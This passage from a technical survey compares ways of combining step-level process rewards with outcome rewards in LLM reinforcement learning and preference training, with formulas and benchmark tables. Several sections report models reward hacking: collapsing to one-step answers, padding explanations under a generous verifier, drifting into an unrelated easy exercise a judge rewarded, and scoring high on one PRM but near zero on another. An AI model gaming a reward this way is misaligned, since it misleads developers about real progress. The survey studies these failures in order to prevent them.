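However, the theorem assumes that the total reward is the sum of the true step rewards, so the two judgments can't conflict. A flawed positive breaks that assumption, because a model fitted to results would have to reward the invalid step or reward the other steps too much. The theorem therefore concerns the cost of labels when the judgments agree, and doesn't help decide between them when they disagree.

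Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy is safe to optimize as a step score. This function measures how much better a step is than that policy's average step from the same point. When a language model writes text, the chosen step fully determines the next state, so the advantage is the step's own reward plus the change in expected future reward, which makes it a case of potential-based shaping. The expected reward itself, which Monte Carlo labels estimate, can lead to a worse policy when used as a step reward, because adding it up over the steps counts the same expected reward repeatedly.

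### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Most attempts to combine the two judgments use correctness scores anyway and try to limit the damage. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward plus all later ones, as the step version of GRPO does. Their method, PURE, credits a step with the lowest reward from that point on:

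$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w \end{cases}$$

Here $r_t$ is the PRM's reward for step $t$ and $w$ is the position of the worst step. Steps after the worst one get no credit because they can't affect the minimum. In practice PURE uses a softer version, which multiplies each reward by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

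Steps with lower rewards get larger weights. As the temperature $T$ approaches 0, all the weight shifts to the worst step, so the weighted sum approaches the lowest step reward.

Their example is a flawed nine-step solution from training, in which the first three steps only plan and the PRM gives negative rewards to wrong steps. With $T = 1$, the credits are:

| Step | PRM reward | Credit under the sum | Credit under PURE |
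|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When the step scores are summed, training strongly encourages the planning and discourages the attempt to solve the problem, so a model can learn to plan and never solve anything. PURE discourages every step, and it discourages the first wrong step most strongly.

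Training with the sum collapsed almost at once, while PURE kept working for longer. In a blog post on the project, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) report a 7-billion-parameter model's average scores on five benchmarks. The model scored 49.3% with step rewards alone, 48.3% with final-answer rewards alone, and 53.3% with step rewards plus a small share of final-answer rewards. Of the 5-point gain over final-answer rewards alone, 4.5 points came from a single benchmark, AMC, a set of 40 competition problems on which the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%.

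The minimum doesn't prevent reward hacking entirely. The 49.3% is from before the model began to exploit the PRM, and final-answer rewards allowed training to continue for 500 updates. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, which favours short solutions, and Cheng and colleagues saw models start writing one step or none. Final-answer rewards also caused trouble when the checker accepted some long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

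### Dropping responses whose signals conflict

Ye and colleagues kept step scores out of the reward altogether. Their method, PROF, uses them only to choose which responses to train on. It gives each response a consistency score:

$$c_i = r_i\left(\frac{1}{H_i}\sum_{h=1}^{H_i} p_{i,h} - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[H_i = 1 \text{ or } H_i \ge 30]\right)$$

The outcome reward $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, $p_{i,h}$ is the PRM's score for step $h$, and $H_i$ is the number of steps. The ranking score is high for right answers with good steps and for wrong answers with bad steps. The penalty $\lambda$, set to 10, puts right answers with a single step or at least 30 steps at the bottom of the ranking.

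PROF samples eight responses, ranks the right and wrong ones separately, and drops the least consistent until four remain, keeping the two groups as balanced as possible. If five are right and three are wrong, it drops three right answers and one wrong one. GRPO then trains on the remaining four using only their outcome rewards.

The paper is inconsistent about how PROF filters wrong answers. One sentence in the method section describes dropping them at random, but the abstract and the algorithm describe ranking them by step score, as with correct answers. The main results come from ranking both groups, and the paper treats random dropping of wrong answers as a separate variant called Filter-Correct.

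Filtering raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 51.7%, against 49.9% for outcome rewards alone and 47.3% for blending. It did worse than outcome rewards on the 2024 AIME, with 17.5% against 20.6%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gap is about one problem. The comparison isn't quite equal, because plain GRPO sampled only four responses per prompt. But when Ye and colleagues balanced the groups and dropped responses at random, they did only slightly better than plain GRPO, so most of the gain seems to come from the step scores.

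PROF discards many good responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged only 30.1% of the discarded responses with right answers to have flawed reasoning. On easy problems this mainly wastes computation, because other responses with right answers remain. The loss is greater when each response takes a lot of computation to generate, or when the PRM gives low scores to a valid but unusual method, since training may then rarely reinforce that method. With eight samples per problem, PROF discards responses with right answers only when there are at least three of them, so on the hardest problems a response with a right answer but flawed reasoning stays in and gets full credit.

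Discarding a wrong answer with good steps has mixed effects too. Training no longer punishes the good steps, but it also learns nothing from the place where the response went wrong, which VPPO would have used. Whether dropping these answers by step score helps seems to depend on the PRM. Ye and colleagues also trained a Llama model, although their PRM had learned from the outputs of Qwen models and was probably less reliable on Llama's:

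| Training of the Llama model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 23.6% |
| Step scores filter wrong answers only | 22.7% |
| Step scores filter both groups | 23.9% |
| Step scores filter right answers only | 25.4% |

### Stopping wrong answers from earning a bonus

A wrong answer often contains many good steps, so its raw step score can be high. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found an average score of about 0.56 among wrong answers. Adding such scores directly to the advantages gives wrong answers a bonus on average, and if every response in a group is wrong, training makes nearly all of them more likely.

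Their method, PROGRS, centres the scores of the wrong answers, which means subtracting the average score of the wrong answers in the group:

$$\tilde{S}_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{right answer} \\ S_i - \bar{S}_{\text{wrong}} & \text{wrong answer} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad A_i = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda \tilde{S}_i$$

$S_i$ is an average of the step scores, minus a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring steps, and $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage from the outcome reward. In one example, a model had to maximize an expression in four variables and wrongly assumed that the maximum occurs when all four are equal. The response scored 0.736 because the rest of its argument was orderly. The wrong answers in its group averaged 0.643, so its bonus was only 0.093.

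Right answers keep their raw scores. Centring them too would reduce the gap between right and wrong answers, and it gave worse results in early tests.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PROGRS scored 74.9% on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of the MATH test. The same method without centring scored 67.8%, below the 69.7% that the outcome reward achieved with twice as many samples. Subtracting one average from the entire group, including right answers, gave 63.8%, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS with the same four samples per prompt. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS led on MATH-500 and two other benchmarks but fell behind the best outcome-only run on AMC, by 57.0% to 66.0%, and slightly behind on both years of AIME.

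Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, use a simpler rule called ReNorm. It turns each step score $p_t$, which lies between 0 and 1, into the reward

$$r_t = p_t + r^{\text{out}} - 1$$

Every step gets a reward between 0 and 1 if the final answer is right, and between −1 and 0 if it is wrong. Each step of the wrong 50-step response now earns −0.1 and each step of the right five-step response earns 0.8, so the right response scores much higher.

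The drawback is that sound steps in a wrong answer never get a positive reward, nor do bad steps in a right answer get a negative one. Right answers also receive more total reward if they have more steps, which could encourage padding. Xu and colleagues didn't see padding in their experiments, where models answered questions using a search engine and settled on a single search per question. On three of the question sets, ReNorm averaged 0.491, compared with 0.446 when they added the summed step scores to the outcome reward and 0.384 when they used both kinds of reward without normalizing them. A later section covers further problems with step rewards for agents.

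### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

All-wrong groups, from which GRPO learns nothing, are common on hard problems. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, eight attempts all fail 66% of the time. *VeriGate* describes a method that uses step scores only in these groups:

$$A_{i,j} = \begin{cases} A_i^{\text{out}} & \text{some answers right, some wrong} \\[4pt] \dfrac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma_c} & \text{all answers wrong} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} p_{i,k}$$

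Here $c_{i,j}$ is the sum of the PRM's scores for step $j$ of response $i$ and all later steps, and $\bar{c}$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of these sums over the group. If all the answers are right, the method does nothing. This rule, called the gate, keeps step scores from affecting any comparison between a right and a wrong answer.

For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gate made a large difference to two ways of using step scores. These are average scores on six benchmarks:

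| Use of step scores | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the scores as the reward | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Sums of later scores, as in the formula | 21.7% | 27.8% |

The outcome reward alone averaged 24.8%, so the gain is a modest 3 points. About two thirds of that gain comes from AMC, where the score rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.0% to 43.6%. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of the relative improvements on each benchmark, so a rise from 6.67% to 10% on AIME counts as a 50% gain.

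In groups where every response is wrong, VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, the method Cheng and colleagues warned about. If a response has four steps that each score 0.8, the sums are 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8, with a mean of 2.0. If the other responses are similar, training encourages the first two steps and discourages the last two, although the PRM rated all four equally. Longer responses also have larger sums. But using each step's own score instead lowered the six-benchmark average to 25.3%, so the later scores seem to carry useful information about whether a step led to progress.

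Scoring a model with a second PRM can help check for reward hacking. On hard problems, a model trained on the product of one PRM's scores averaged 0.508 from that PRM but only 0.033 from a different one. The model trained with VeriGate averaged 0.201 and 0.142 from the same two PRMs. Both models solved fewer than 2% of these problems, so the first model's high score mostly reflects how one particular PRM assigns scores.

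### Ranking only the right answers

As a model improves, it more often gets every answer in a group right, and the outcome reward again provides no signal. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, measured how often this and the all-wrong case occurred while they trained a 7-billion-parameter model. The share of responses with an advantage of zero rose from about 40% to 69%. Their method adds a second advantage that compares right answers only with each other:

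$$A_i = A_i^{\text{out}} + \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_i - \bar{q}_{\text{right}}}{\sigma_{\text{right}}} & \text{right answer} \\[4pt] 0 & \text{wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

A language model assigns the quality score $q_i$ by comparing the solution with a reference. It gives 0 for a fatal flaw, 0.5 for minor faults and 1 for fully correct reasoning. Because the model grades the whole argument rather than each step, PAPO is only indirect evidence about PRMs.

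Suppose four of eight answers are right, with grades of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. Their advantages are 1.90, 1.90, 0.70 and −0.51, and each wrong answer gets −1. Training now discourages the fatally flawed right answer, but less than it discourages the wrong ones. Every right answer always gets a higher advantage than every wrong one in groups of eight, the size Tan and colleagues used, but this isn't guaranteed in larger groups. If eight of 16 answers are right and only one of them is flawed, the flawed one gets −1.65, below the −1 for wrong answers.

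PAPO reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench, while training with the outcome reward alone peaked at 46.3% and then declined to 43.0%. PAPO also outperformed the outcome reward in 28 of 30 comparisons across five models and six benchmarks. Multiplying the grade by the outcome reward gave only 46.7%, because the difference between right and wrong answers far outweighs the differences among right ones when GRPO normalizes the rewards.

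When the grade was the only reward, accuracy rose to 44.0% at first but eventually collapsed. Responses grew longer, and accuracy later fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 updates while the grades approached the maximum of 1. On a hard number theory problem, all three responses from the collapsed model began sensibly and then drifted into the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors, which was easy to solve neatly and which the judge had apparently been rewarding.

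Any extra signal would break the ties between right answers, so Tan and colleagues replaced the grades with random numbers or with the length of the response. These are OlympiadBench scores from a matched set of runs:

| Signal added to the outcome reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Grades, among right answers | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Random, three levels | 42.4% | 37.4% |
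| Random, five levels | 42.9% | 38.5% |
| Length, among right answers | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Length, among all answers | 43.1% | 1.7% |

Random signals did harm and rewarding length helped only briefly, so the grades must contain real information about quality. In a separate check on 332 correct answers, the judge's grade matched the majority of three human graders 94.6% of the time. However, the judge gave only 11 of these answers a 0, so the check provides little evidence of how well it recognizes fatal flaws.

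The methods that work on groups of responses use step or quality scores at different points in training:

| Method | All answers wrong | Mixed | All answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROF | No signal | Scores choose which responses to keep | No signal |
| PROGRS | Scores rank the wrong answers | Scores adjust every advantage | Scores add a bonus |
| VeriGate | Scores rank the steps | Outcome reward only | No signal |
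| PAPO | No signal | Scores rank the right answers | Scores rank the right answers |

VeriGate is most useful for problems a model rarely solves, and PAPO for problems it usually solves. Neither ranks wrong answers above right ones at the group sizes tested. A developer could therefore combine them, using step scores in all-wrong groups and quality grades among right answers. In mixed groups, only PAPO rewards a flawed positive less than a sound solution without also giving a bonus to wrong answers that look good.

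### When the judge is too generous

These methods limit the harm a bad judge can do, but the type of error it makes also matters. The effect of error type is hard to study in mathematics because nobody has a perfect judge of steps to compare with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) presents a task where such a judge exists. A 4-billion-parameter model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked a request, citing features such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can compute exactly which features were enough to settle each decision.

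The true reward is high if the model cites those features and no others. It therefore scores the reasons for a decision, not the steps of a solution. Arunkumar and colleagues trained copies of the model on flawed versions of this reward and measured the true reward as well. Every copy started at 0.731:

| Reward used in training | True reward at the end |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough | 0.667 and 0.639 |
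| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.641 |
| Access policy with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Decision only, reasons ignored | 0.714 |

Where a row has two numbers, each comes from a separate run. The second reward is too generous because it doesn't penalize citing extra features. The model learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features when three determined the decision. In the first run, this flawed reward reached 0.940 on test cases while the true reward fell to 0.667.

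Random errors made the reward too strict on average. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that such errors only weaken the training signal, but in their own results, the model trained with errors on 15% or 30% of features ended below its starting point and about as low as under the generous reward. The strict rewards fell during training, which would warn a developer, while the generous reward rose and made the training look successful.

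A reward can also score responses too high or too low without doing harm, if it still ranks them correctly. The policy with a missing rule gave scores far below the true ones, but the model improved about as much as it did with the exact reward. This somewhat supports methods such as PROGRS and PAPO, which compare responses within a group instead of relying on absolute scores.

To predict the damage before training, Arunkumar and colleagues showed each flawed reward pairs of explanations whose true quality they knew. They combined the results in a simple formula:

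$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \, s \, u$$

Damage is the true reward lost compared with exact training, $s$ is how often the flawed reward prefers the worse explanation, and $u$ is the share of updates in which that reward gives any training signal. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for generous rewards and 0.77 for strict ones, so the same rate of ranking errors caused about 2.3 times as much damage when the reward was generous.

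The exact numbers don't carry over to other setups. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and models, generous rewards again did more harm for the same rate of ranking errors, but the constants were much smaller. The damage from the "enough features" reward was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and they couldn't explain the difference.

Developers can still run the same kind of test on a PRM. They would collect pairs of solutions of known quality, including some with correct but useless extra steps, then count how often the PRM scores the worse solution higher and check whether its scores tend to be too high. Arunkumar and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it scored the worse explanation higher in only 9% of pairs and tended to score slightly low. Training on its scores ended at a true reward of 0.865, about the same as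 training on the exact reward, though they tried this only once.

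## What happens to good parts of a rejected response?

DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected response, including its good parts. A developer can adjust the rewards in the last section step by step, but an ordinary preference pair has only one label for two complete responses. The amount of harm this does depends on where the two responses differ.

### One coefficient for every token

DPO gives each response a score $s(y)$, which is $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability relative to the reference model. For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

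$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta c\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x, y_{l,<t})\right]$$

$$c = \sigma\left(s(y_l)-s(y_w)\right)$$

Here $y_{w,t}$ is token $t$ of the chosen response, $y_{l,t}$ is token $t$ of the rejected one, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before token $t$. Training moves the model against the gradient, so it pushes every token of the chosen response up and every token of the rejected response down, all with the same strength $\beta c$.

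The number $c$ can differ between pairs, but it is always the same for every token in a pair. At the start of training both scores are zero, so $c$ is 0.5. Once the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, $c$ falls to 0.12 and the pair has less influence.

Suppose the rejected response is the solution about the prime divisors of 1092, which has ten sound steps before it wrongly divides 91 by 3. DPO applies the same coefficient to the bad division as to the ten sound steps, but the resulting changes in probability differ. The probability of a token the model was almost certain to write barely changes, while an unusual but good choice of method can become much less likely.

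### Shared openings cancel

A common complaint about DPO is that it punishes the correct steps that come before an error. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, report this as the motivation for an earlier method, Step-DPO. The complaint is wrong for pairs in which both responses begin with the same words. Let $p$ be the shared opening, and let $a$ and $b$ be the endings of the chosen and rejected responses. Then

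$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, p) - \log \pi_\theta(b \mid x, p)$$

The opening adds the same term, $\log \pi_\theta(p \mid x)$, to the log-probability of both responses, so it cancels in the difference. The reference model's term for the opening cancels too. If the chosen solution has the same first ten steps and then correctly divides 91 by 7, DPO has no direct effect on those ten steps. It can still change them indirectly, because the same parameters produce all of the model's text.

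DPO penalizes the good parts of a rejected response that come after it diverges from the preferred one. Two independently sampled solutions often diverge within the first sentence. The preferred solution might begin "Let $x$ be the number of apples" and the rejected one "Call the number of apples $x$". Both openings are fine, but DPO raises the probability of the first and lowers the probability of the second.

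Some of the harm to good parts cancels out over many pairs. Suppose 100 pairs for one problem all have about the same $c$, and a sound first step opens 50 of the chosen solutions and 30 of the rejected ones. Training then makes that step more likely overall. Another first step may be just as valid but lead to a long calculation that the model often gets wrong. If it opens 20 of the chosen solutions and 40 of the rejected ones, training makes it less likely. The harm lasts mainly when a good part appears more often in rejected responses than in chosen ones.

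Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *PIPA*, found signs of harm beyond the rejected response. Relative to the reference model, the probability of correct answers fell under DPO, although DPO is supposed to favour them, and rose under the step-level loss of Step-DPO. Their explanation is that some steps in wrong answers are correct and resemble steps in right answers, so lowering the probability of the first also lowers the probability of the second.

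However, the drop in probability didn't reduce accuracy much. One model scored 46.94% on MATH after DPO and 46.96% after training with the step-level loss, and the other scored 47.78% and 48.38%. A model can assign less probability to the correct answers in its training data and still solve about as many problems.

### Comparing single steps

Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues proposed in 2024, moves the comparison to the first wrong step. Someone finds the first error in a solution, at step $k$, and obtains a correct step to replace it. The training pair consists of the good step $s^w$ and the bad step $s^l$, which both follow the same correct steps $s_{<k}$:

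$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s^w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s^w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s^l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s^l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right)\right]$$

This is ordinary DPO on a pair with a shared opening, except that both responses stop after the first step where they differ. Sound steps before the error aren't penalized because both responses share them, and good steps after it aren't penalized because they are left out. The method requires locating the error, which was originally done by GPT-4 or people. It also provides no training signal for the other steps, including good ones it could have encouraged.

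Xu and colleagues keep complete solutions and weight the steps instead. Their method, Full-Step-DPO, multiplies each step's part of the DPO gradient by a weight $\alpha_i$ that depends on a PRM's score $r_i$:

$$\alpha_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} & \text{chosen solution} \\[8pt] \dfrac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} & \text{rejected solution} \end{cases}$$

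In a chosen solution, training pushes hardest on the best steps. In a rejected solution, it pushes hardest on the worst. Suppose a rejected solution has two good steps that score 0.9 and a bad one that scores 0.1:

| | Each good step | Bad step |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0$ | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| $\gamma = 5$ | 0.02 | 0.96 |

Xu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5 and found that accuracy fell when it was much higher or lower. Since the PRM's scores lie between 0 and 1, this setting gives the worst step at most $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times the weight of the best one. Full-Step-DPO therefore still pushes down the good parts of a rejected solution, though somewhat less than the bad parts.

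The weighting also means that an opening shared by both solutions no longer cancels out. Suppose the chosen solution has three steps that all score 0.9, so each gets a weight of 0.33. The first two steps of the rejected solution in the example get 0.29 each. If those two steps are identical in both solutions, training makes them slightly more likely.

These are accuracies on MATH:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
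|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

Full-Step-DPO performed best for every model, usually by a modest margin over Step-DPO. On two harder problem sets outside the training data, it improved on the starting model in seven of eight cases.

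The collapse of Qwen2-7B under DPO is too large for good steps in rejected solutions to be the only cause. Other researchers have used DPO on mathematics without such a collapse, so something in this setup probably made training unstable. Part of Full-Step-DPO's advantage may come from its normalization, which makes the weights in each solution add up to 1, so a long rejected solution no longer gets more total weight than a short chosen one.

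### Valid steps and promising steps

One step can be judged better than another because it is logically valid or because it is more likely to lead to the right answer. Step-DPO uses the first standard. Full-Step-DPO uses something close to the second, because Xu and colleagues trained its PRM without any judgments of individual steps. They sampled 32 solutions to each problem and labelled every step of a solution 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A sound step in a failed solution therefore gets a 0, but the PRM can still learn to score that kind of step highly if it also appears in many successful solutions.

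Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPO*, give a theoretical account of the second standard. They measure a step by its advantage, the change it makes to the model's chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Their theorem concerns pairs of steps that the reference model wrote from the same starting point, where the preferred step is the one with the higher advantage $A$. In that setting, the best policy under a step-by-step version of DPO is the same as the one that maximizes

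$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\; e^{A(y_i)/\beta}\right]$$

where $y_i$ is step $i$ and the average is over solutions from the reference model. Training on the pairs is then equivalent to imitating the reference model's own steps, with much more weight on those that improve its chances.

Suppose that partway through a solution, a model has a 40% chance of success. One possible next step would raise it to 60% and another would lower it to 20%, so their advantages are 0.2 and −0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are $e^{2} = 7.4$ and $e^{-2} = 0.14$.

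The theorem assumes that step preferences follow the chance of later success and doesn't prove that they should. If people prefer steps because they are valid, the result doesn't apply. Validity and chance of success conflict most over guesses. If steps are judged by chance of success, as with Monte Carlo labels, an unjustified step that states the correct answer would beat a sound step that leaves hard work to do, so training would reward flawed positives.

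The algorithm that Yu and colleagues tested is simpler than the one in the theorem. It estimates each step's advantage from four continuations and picks the step with the highest advantage. The model then writes new solutions from that point, and a successful one and a failed one form a DPO pair. Their shared opening cancels in the DPO loss, so training concentrates on what follows.

This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 82.4% with ordinary DPO to 86.8%. It also improved the results of all five training algorithms on all seven test sets, though the gains on the two AIME sets amount to one or two problems out of 30. The choice of restart point seems to matter. In a reinforcement learning version, restarting from the critical step gave about 88% on MATH, compared with about 80% for restarting from a random step and for not restarting. Generating the extra continuations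 increased the computation needed to prepare the DPO data by a factor of 1.8.

People tended to agree about which steps were critical. Yu and colleagues showed 50 students five solutions and asked them to choose the most critical of four steps, one of which the algorithm had picked. Between 44% and 88% chose the algorithm's step, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

### Keeping both labels

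A method can also use step labels without giving up the label on the whole answer. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, build on Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad and so doesn't need pairs. They add a second term that does the same for each step. Without its optional weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answers}}\left[1 - \sigma\left(\pm\beta(\rho_y - z_y)\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{steps}}\left[1 - \sigma\left(\pm\beta(\rho_h - z_h)\right)\right]$$

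Here $\rho_y$ is the log of how much more likely answer $y$ is under the model being trained than under the reference model, and $\rho_h$ is the same quantity for step $h$. The baselines $z_y$ and $z_h$ measure how far the model has drifted from the reference overall. The sign is plus for right answers and sound steps, and minus for wrong answers and flawed steps.

Each step thus receives one push from the answer's label and another from its own. If the two pushes are equally strong, the effect at the start of training is:

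| | Sound step | Flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Two pushes up | The pushes cancel |
| **Wrong answer** | The pushes cancel | Two pushes down |

In the coin puzzle, DPO would raise the probability of the baseless weighing that led to the right answer and lower the probability of the valid procedure that led to the wrong one. Step-KTO with equal pushes would leave both roughly unchanged.

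The pushes may well be unequal. Lin and colleagues write the second term of the formula as an average over steps. In a ten-step solution, each step's own label would then be about a tenth as strong as the answer's label, so good steps in wrong answers would still be pushed down.

In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a reference solution and had it judge each step. After one round of training, an 8-billion-parameter model that started at 53.4% on MATH-500 scored 59.4% with Step-KTO, 56.8% with Step-DPO and 56.2% with KTO. Step-KTO's lead over Step-DPO was 13 problems. On AMC, Step-DPO scored higher than Step-KTO, 27.5% to 22.5%, a gap of only two problems.

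Lin and colleagues didn't report later rounds for Step-DPO. After three rounds, Step-KTO reached 63.2% on MATH-500 and KTO reached 60.6%. The step labels affected the reasoning less than one might expect. Among correct answers, the share with a flawed step fell from 27.3% to 19.9% with Step-KTO and to 21.1% with KTO, which uses no step labels.

The PIPA experiments suggest that Step-KTO's advantage over Step-DPO depends on more than the loss. Wang and colleagues applied the two loss functions to the same paired data, without the special procedures each method uses to generate examples. On MATH, Step-KTO scored slightly higher than Step-DPO with one model (47.38% vs. 46.96%) and lower with the other (45.64% vs. 48.38%).

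They also compared several algorithms with and without step labels. These included two versions of their own method, which trains the model to estimate the probability that an answer or step is correct. Across algorithms, models and paired or unpaired data, there are 14 such comparisons for each test:

| | Step labels raised accuracy | No change | Step labels lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 11 | 1 | 2 |
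| GSM8K | 5 | 1 | 8 |

The differences were all under 3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues conclude that step labels help with hard reasoning but may be unnecessary or harmful on simple problems. That makes sense for GSM8K, where solutions are short and a wrong answer has fewer good steps to preserve.

Step labels also depend on the threshold for counting a step as correct. Wang and colleagues estimated each step's value on a scale from −1 to 1 and counted a step in a wrong answer as correct only if its value was at least 0.5. They set this strict threshold because a step can be correct and still lead the solution in an unhelpful direction. An intermediate threshold worked best. Their labels could therefore credit good steps in a wrong answer, but they counted every step in a right answer as correct, even if it was flawed.

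For open-ended writing, *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) keeps the overall preference and adds sentence scores. GPT-4 scored every sentence on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. If the shorter response has $N$ sentences, the method pairs the $N$ best sentences of the chosen response with the $N$ worst of the rejected one and applies a weighted DPO loss to each pair.

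This protects good sentences only when the rejected response is the longer one. If it has eight sentences and the chosen response has five, the three best rejected sentences drop out. If the rejected response has five and the chosen response has eight, all five rejected sentences stay in, and training pushes down even the best of them.

The gains over DPO were small. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the method raised the win rate from 29.4% to 30.3% for one model and from 25.9% to 27.0% for another. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 2 points in each direction. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, it raised the scores from 7.28 to 7.43 and from 7.20 to 7.44. GPT-4 models both judged the results and provided the sentence scores, so the trained models may partly have learned GPT-4 models' preferences.

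A third arrangement uses the two signals in sequence. *RegionAgent* (2026) trains first on steps and then on whole trajectories, which are complete sequences of steps. If a step is preferred in its own comparison but appears mostly in rejected trajectories, the second stage can undo part of the first stage's training.

### Dropping the conflicting pairs

The simplest option is not to train on conflicting pairs at all, much as PROF drops responses in reinforcement learning. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* applies this idea to pairs that each have a label for one aspect, such as honesty. The paper defines a conflict as a pair in which the response that wins on aspect $k$ has the lower overall quality:

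$$r_k(x, y_w) > r_k(x, y_l) \quad \text{but} \quad r^*(x, y_w) < r^*(x, y_l)$$

Here $r_k$ is the true score for aspect $k$ and $r^*$ is the true overall score. Nearly 30% of the samples in UltraFeedback contain an explicit conflict, by the paper's count.

Nobody can observe the true overall score, so the method checks whether the other aspects support the label. Its measure is called preference divergence:

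$$\mathrm{PD} = -\sum_{k' \ne k} \left[r_{k'}(x, y_w) - r_{k'}(x, y_l)\right]$$

Suppose a label marks response A as more helpful than response B, but B scores higher by 0.6 for honesty, 0.2 for following instructions and 0.8 for truthfulness. The divergence is the sum of these differences, 1.6, so the label conflicts with the other aspects. If A were instead ahead on those aspects by 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence would be −1.5 and the label would agree with them.

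To estimate the missing scores, the researchers trained a small reward model to judge each aspect and limited each score gap to between −1 and 1. They also corrected for length, because reward models tend to favour longer responses. They then ran ordinary DPO on the 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with the lowest divergence values.

The same quantity can reduce a pair's weight instead of removing it. The researchers derived a version of DPO for several aspects that adds the divergence inside the loss:

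$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\kappa M + \mathrm{PD}\right)\right]$$

$M$ is the difference between the two DPO scores and $\kappa$ is the number of aspects. At the start of training $M$ is zero, so the size of a pair's update is proportional to $\sigma(-\mathrm{PD})$. This value is 0.17 for the conflicting pair in the example and 0.82 for the supported one.

The next table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

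| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, labelled for one aspect each | 21.1% | 15.6% |
| All pairs, labelled for overall preference | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| All pairs, conflicting ones down-weighted | 24.7% | 18.4% |
| Random 30% | 19.6% | 16.0% |
| 30% with the lowest divergence | 26.1% | 22.2% |

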